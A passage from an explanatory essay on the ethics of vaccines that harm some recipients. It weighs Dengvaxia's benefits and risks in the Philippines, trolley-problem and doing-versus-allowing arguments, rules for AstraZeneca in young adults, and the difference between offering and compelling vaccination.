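| Never infected | 1.57% | 1.09% | 4,800 more admissions |

The benefit to previously infected children is clear. The harm to children not previously infected is less certain at these ages, because the vaccine multiplied their risk by an estimated 1.41 (range 0.74 to 2.68). Across all ages from 2 to 16 the estimate was 1.75 (1.14 to 2.70), and there is a biological reason to believe the harm is real.

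The WHO's advisers then worked out how the balance depends on the share of children already infected. *Deliberations of the SAGE working group* (Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues, 2018) gives the totals for a share of 80% and the ratios for 70%. The other figures below are calculated from the same rates, per million children vaccinated over five years.

| Already infected | Admissions prevented | Admissions caused | Severe cases prevented | Severe cases caused |
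|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,500 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,150 |
| 70% | 10,500 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 700 |
| 80% | 12,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 460 |

Where 80% of children have been infected, the vaccine prevents about 13 admissions for each admission it causes, and about 7 severe cases for each severe case it causes. If the trial rates held everywhere, it would prevent more admissions than it caused wherever more than about a quarter of children had been infected. The share would have to be above 37% for it to prevent more severe cases than it caused, and severe cases are a better guide to deaths.

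### The Philippines

The Philippines had started vaccinating schoolchildren in April 2016. Some doctors criticised the programme, and Janette Garin, who was health secretary when it began, warned that practitioners who spread "misinformation" would be responsible for every dengue death the vaccine could have prevented. She was blaming them for deaths that would result from not vaccinating. The government stopped the programme in December 2017, after more than 830,000 children had been vaccinated, according to Scientific American's *How the World's First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*. By September 2018 the health department had counted 154 deaths among them, the vast majority unrelated to the vaccine. If one child in 2,000 of that age dies each year from all causes, about 400 of the 830,000 would have died in a year even without the vaccine.

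It is harder to tell which cases the vaccine caused than it is for VITT, because the illness is ordinary dengue. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* applies the trial rates separately to previously infected and never-infected children. If 80% were infected before vaccination, this method implies that the vaccine caused about 16% of dengue admissions among vaccinated children. For an admitted child known to have had no earlier infection, the chance that the vaccine was the cause would be only 31%. For severe dengue in such a child it would be 57%, which would pass a court's "more likely than not" test, though the trial estimate behind it is very imprecise.

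Follow-up has not settled how large the harm is. *Effect of single-dose, live, attenuated dengue vaccine in children* compared children in Cebu who had received one dose with unvaccinated children. Among those with no earlier infection, 17 of 182 vaccinated children and 9 of 138 unvaccinated children had confirmed dengue within three years. Chance could explain the difference, but the only children in this group who needed hospital treatment were vaccinated.

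The legal disputes have continued for nine years since the programme ended. In October 2026 the Sandiganbayan, the Philippine anti-corruption court, acquitted Garin and other officials of graft and of misusing public funds over the 3.55-billion-peso purchase (Laqui (2026), in *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case*). The charges concerned the purchase, so the court did not have to decide whether the vaccine had killed anyone. On 2 December Garin and other doctors filed perjury complaints against Tony Leachon, a physician who had testified about the programme (Antonio (2026), in *Doctors file raps vs Leachon over Dengvaxia*).

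### The trolley comparison

In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Rosenbaum (2018), in *Trolleyology and the Dengue Vaccine Dilemma*, compared this with the choice facing governments in countries with dengue, where vaccinating would prevent many severe cases but cause some others.

The comparison captures the conflict but differs from the vaccine decision in important ways. The person on the side track is safe until someone diverts the trolley, whereas never-infected children are already at risk from dengue. Where the disease is very common, most of them will eventually have two infections, and in the models the vaccine brings the dangerous one forward without making it more likely over a lifetime. Wilder-Smith and her co-authors caution that the trial data can't confirm this, and that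 bringing forward a potentially fatal illness matters morally in any case.

Another difference is that neither the authority nor the children know who is on the side track, meaning which children have never been infected. In a place where 80% have been infected, vaccination cuts the chance of a dengue admission over five years from 1.7% to 0.6% for a child who doesn't know. On that evidence each child has a reason to accept, just as the English in their late fifties did. But a blood test could show which children have been infected. The working group contrasts Dengvaxia with rotavirus vaccine, where nobody can predict which infants will suffer a blocked bowel. It suggests that because never-infected children are "technically identifiable", the duty to do no harm might require finding them and not vaccinating them.

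Testing children for past infection before vaccinating them can also cause harm, through delay and wrong results. In 2018 laboratories could test for past infection, but no rapid test had been validated for use at the clinic, and developing one might have taken years. Where 80% of children have already been infected, vaccination prevents about 200 hospital admissions per million children a month, averaged over five years, and causes about 1,000 in all. Waiting more than about five months for a perfect test would therefore lead to more admissions than vaccinating everyone. A real test would also miss some children who could benefit from the vaccine and wrongly clear some never-infected children to receive it. If it wrongly cleared one in five never-infected children, 4% of all children would still receive a vaccine that was bad for them, compared with 0.4% if it wrongly cleared one in fifty.

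In April 2018, the WHO's advisers nevertheless preferred testing. They noted that ethicists have not agreed how many cases a vaccine must prevent for each one it causes, and gave weight to public confidence and practical problems. Very few places had infection rates as high as 80% among nine-year-olds. Even at the main trial sites, chosen because dengue was common there, only about 76% of children aged 9 to 12 had been infected. Mass vaccination limited to places that met the 80% level would have reached few children, so rejecting it gave up less benefit than the figures per million suggest.

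Answers to trolley problems may be a poor guide to such decisions. Dahl and Oftedal (2018), in *Trolley Dilemmas Fail to Predict Ethical Judgment in a Hypothetical Vaccination Context*, asked 68 members and staff of research ethics committees about trolley problems and vaccine trials. The respondents' answers to the trolley problems did not predict their judgements about the trials.

### The doctrine of doing and allowing

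Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equally great harm. A person can do harm while keeping still, or allow it by acting. A driver who simply keeps her foot on the accelerator and hits a pedestrian has killed him, while a doctor who switches off a dying patient's ventilator, on many accounts, allows the illness to run its course. The philosopher Philippa Foot, quoted in Youngjae Lee's *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, distinguishes deaths from "a sequence that we originate" from deaths in one that we allow to continue. By that test, vaccinators cause VITT deaths, while whoever orders a pause allows deaths from the virus, even though ordering it is an act.

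In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn gave what is probably the best defence of the view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. He argued that people should have the main say over what happens to their own bodies and lives. If others were allowed to kill someone whenever this saved a larger number, that person's life would in effect be a resource for everyone else. His argument explains why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. A right to be rescued cannot be as strong as the right not to be killed, because it would give each person a claim on other people's bodies and efforts.

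Quinn's defence is a weaker objection to vaccination than it first appears, because an adult who accepts a vaccine knowing its risks has exercised the control that the doctrine protects. A pause takes that choice away. People may have no right to demand a dose from the state, but a government that also forbids them to buy one is doing more than declining to help.

The surgeon also uses the healthy patient's death to save the others. A Dengvaxia programme does not use some children as a means to save others, because vaccinating a never-infected child does nothing to protect a previously infected one. But this also means that the harm to never-infected children achieves little, since the programme vaccinates both groups only to avoid the cost and delay of finding out which children have been infected.

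Most supporters of the doctrine also accept that a large enough number of lives can override it, but they seldom say how many. One philosopher's example of a low threshold is killing one person to save ten. In a place where 80% of people have already been infected with dengue, Dengvaxia would meet that threshold for hospital admissions, preventing 13 for each one it causes, but not for severe cases, preventing 7 for each one it causes.

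### Whether governments are different

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one doesn't apply to governments, even if it matters for individuals. For example, they think that if each execution deterred 18 murders, as one study had estimated, a state that refused to execute would be choosing more deaths and could not excuse itself by saying it had merely failed to act.

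They argue that a government always has some policy on murder, so it is always choosing between packages of measures. Leaving an old law in place is as much a choice as passing a new one. They then list the usual reasons for judging individuals' acts more harshly than their omissions, and argue that none applies to officials. People who harm others generally show worse character than people who fail to help, but character matters little when judging a policy. A general duty to help would restrict private citizens' freedom, but officials can't complain that protecting the public restricts theirs. Assessing every omission by every citizen would overwhelm the legal system, but a government's failures to protect people are far fewer, and protecting people is its job.

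The argument fits vaccines better than executions. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replies that deliberate killing is a distinct wrong even for a state with a duty to protect, and calls the deterrence studies highly suspect. Her main objection does not apply to vaccination, because a state that vaccinates foresees a few deaths but intends none. The estimates of lives saved are also much more reliable for vaccines, at least when the disease is common and the vaccine's effect has been measured.

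Lee accepts that a government cannot avoid acting, but thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument is misdirected because it does not refute Foot's distinction between starting a fatal sequence and allowing one. He also thinks the argument has implausible implications. After Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next decade to the repeal. Lee says that, on their reasoning, the government killed those people, and an absurdly low limit might be obligatory. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis", since they accept that a road's benefits can outweigh the deaths from building it. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a government may sometimes accept more deaths for other benefits, and premise 2 would have to account for those benefits.

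Lee nonetheless doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm can settle the matter for a state. He imagines a prisoner who must kill a man to free five children. Her case for refusing is weaker if the children are her own, because she owes them protection, and a state owes its citizens protection too. This duty has limits, since a father still may not kill a stranger for his organs to save his own five children. *Killing in Good Conscience* raises the related objection that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify any state injustice that promised a net saving of lives.

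Lee's answer is that states hold unusual power over people, so the public rightly limits how they may use it. He was writing about punishment, where the limits include proof beyond reasonable doubt. For vaccines, the obvious counterparts are honest information and consent. These limits restrict what an authority may do to people, but they give it little reason to withhold a vaccine from people who want it and whose own risk it lowers. The fact that the authority would cause the vaccine deaths is therefore not enough to justify a pause, and its supporters need to show that it protects people.

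### Three rules for young adults

The hard cases are vaccines that may be bad for the person who receives them but good for others. Pugh and his co-authors compare three rules. The direct benefit rule allows a vaccine for a group only if its expected benefit to that group, minus its expected harm, reaches a set threshold. The total benefit rule also counts the protection of other people. The two-step rule allows a vaccine outright if its direct benefit is large, and otherwise requires both a minimum direct benefit and a minimum total benefit.

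The direct benefit of a vaccine is the number of intensive care admissions it prevents minus the number of clots it causes, per 100,000 people. For people in their twenties, the Winton Centre's figures for the AstraZeneca vaccine give a direct benefit of −0.3 at low exposure, +1.1 at medium and +5.8 at high. The two-step rule here allows the vaccine straight away if the direct benefit is 2 or more. Pugh and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, so those in the table are examples.

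| Rule | Low exposure (−0.3) | Medium exposure (+1.1) | High exposure (+5.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit, threshold 0 | Withhold | Allow | Allow |
| Direct benefit, threshold 2 | Withhold | Withhold | Allow |
| Total benefit, threshold 0 | Allow if it prevents over 0.3 admissions in others | Allow | Allow |
| Two-step, minimum direct benefit 0 | Withhold | Allow if total benefit is large enough | Allow |
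| Two-step, minimum direct benefit −0.5 | Allow if total benefit is large enough | Allow if total benefit is large enough | Allow |

A threshold of zero means the vaccine should do the group no net harm. One reason to set a higher, more cautious threshold is to protect public confidence. A vaccine that was 90% effective but killed half its recipients would still benefit anyone with more than a 55% chance of dying of the disease, but using it would probably frighten people away from other vaccines. But any direct benefit threshold is paternalistic. It would prevent a 25-year-old who cares for a frail grandmother from choosing the vaccine for her grandmother's sake, or a nurse who knows that her own exposure is far above average from choosing it for herself.

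Counting benefits to others could easily change the verdict at low exposure. Over 16 weeks the virus would infect about 2,200 of every 100,000 people, and the Winton figures imply about one intensive care admission for every 170 infections in unvaccinated people in their fifties. Vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would therefore make up the shortfall of 0.3 if it prevented about 50 infections in that older group. If the older people had already had a vaccine that cut their admissions by 80%, vaccinating the younger group would have to prevent about 250. Either number is plausible, but in spring 2021 there was little good evidence of how well the vaccines reduced transmission. And if young adults could have had the Pfizer vaccine a week later, it would have provided most of the same indirect benefit.

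A worse problem with the total benefit rule is that it sets no limit on the harm a group may suffer for others. Pugh and his co-authors think people may have a duty to take small risks for their fellow citizens, like the duty to pull a child out of a pond, but hardly a duty to take large risks that benefit others only slightly. They expect the two-step rule, which does set a limit, to win the widest support, and suggest that a moderately cautious version might have justified suspending AstraZeneca at first only for younger people. They think none of the rules supported a complete suspension in mid-2021 if other vaccines were still scarce.

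The two-step rule looks like the best of the three, but its results depend on thresholds that nobody has found a neutral way to set. One proposal is to base them on risks society already accepts, such as those of anaesthesia or firefighting, but it isn't clear why a limit meant for ordinary life should apply in a pandemic.

All three rules also depend on how an authority divides people into groups. In a place where 80% have been infected with dengue, Dengvaxia has a large direct benefit for children as a whole and passes every rule. For never-infected children alone, the direct benefit is negative, so the vaccine fails the direct benefit rule. An authority could therefore approve a vaccine that harms some people by not finding out who they are. A sensible addition would be to divide a group whenever a practical test exists and its results could change the decision.

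Whether a vaccine's risk is acceptable can also depend on the alternatives. According to KQED's *The Vaccine Dilemma*, the small risk of polio from the oral Sabin vaccine became intolerable once a safer, more expensive injected vaccine could replace it.

### Offering, recommending and requiring

These rules cover whether people may have a vaccine, not how hard an authority may press them to take it. The more pressure an authority applies, the less it can rely on their consent.

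An authority that only offers a vaccine has to make sure that people understand the risk. The JCVI's advice of April 2021 came close to this for adults under 30, who could still choose AstraZeneca. Consent counts for little if the authority leaves out the most important fact. Filipino parents in 2016 needed to know that Dengvaxia might be worse for a child who had never had dengue, even though that was still only a theory. Most recipients were too young to decide for themselves. A parent can accept a risk that is in the child's interest, but has much less right to accept one for the child purely to benefit strangers than an adult volunteer has to accept one for themselves.

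People who accept a recommendation usually trust the authority's judgement that the vaccine is good for them. If the main benefit goes to others, the authority should say so. A young adult may be glad to accept a tiny risk to protect older people, but can't do so knowingly if officials present the vaccine as self-protection. The state also takes on an obligation to anyone the vaccine harms, as Hallett recognised.

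Making the vaccine compulsory removes people's consent, which was the reply to Quinn's defence of the doctrine, so the authority needs a much better justification. Fewer expected deaths overall would not be enough. The vaccine should also leave the people compelled to take it at lower risk and substantially protect others, and an offer or recommendation should have proved inadequate. The last condition matters because a voluntary programme can often prevent most of the deaths.

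Penalties vary too, and a fine is much less intrusive than a forced injection. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, a Massachusetts pastor who had refused smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. But the judges indicated that their ruling did not cover an adult for whom vaccination would be seriously dangerous. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the Czech Republic's fines on parents who refused routine childhood vaccines and its exclusion of unvaccinated children from nursery schools. Czech law exempted children for whom a vaccine was medically unsafe, and no one vaccinated the others by force.
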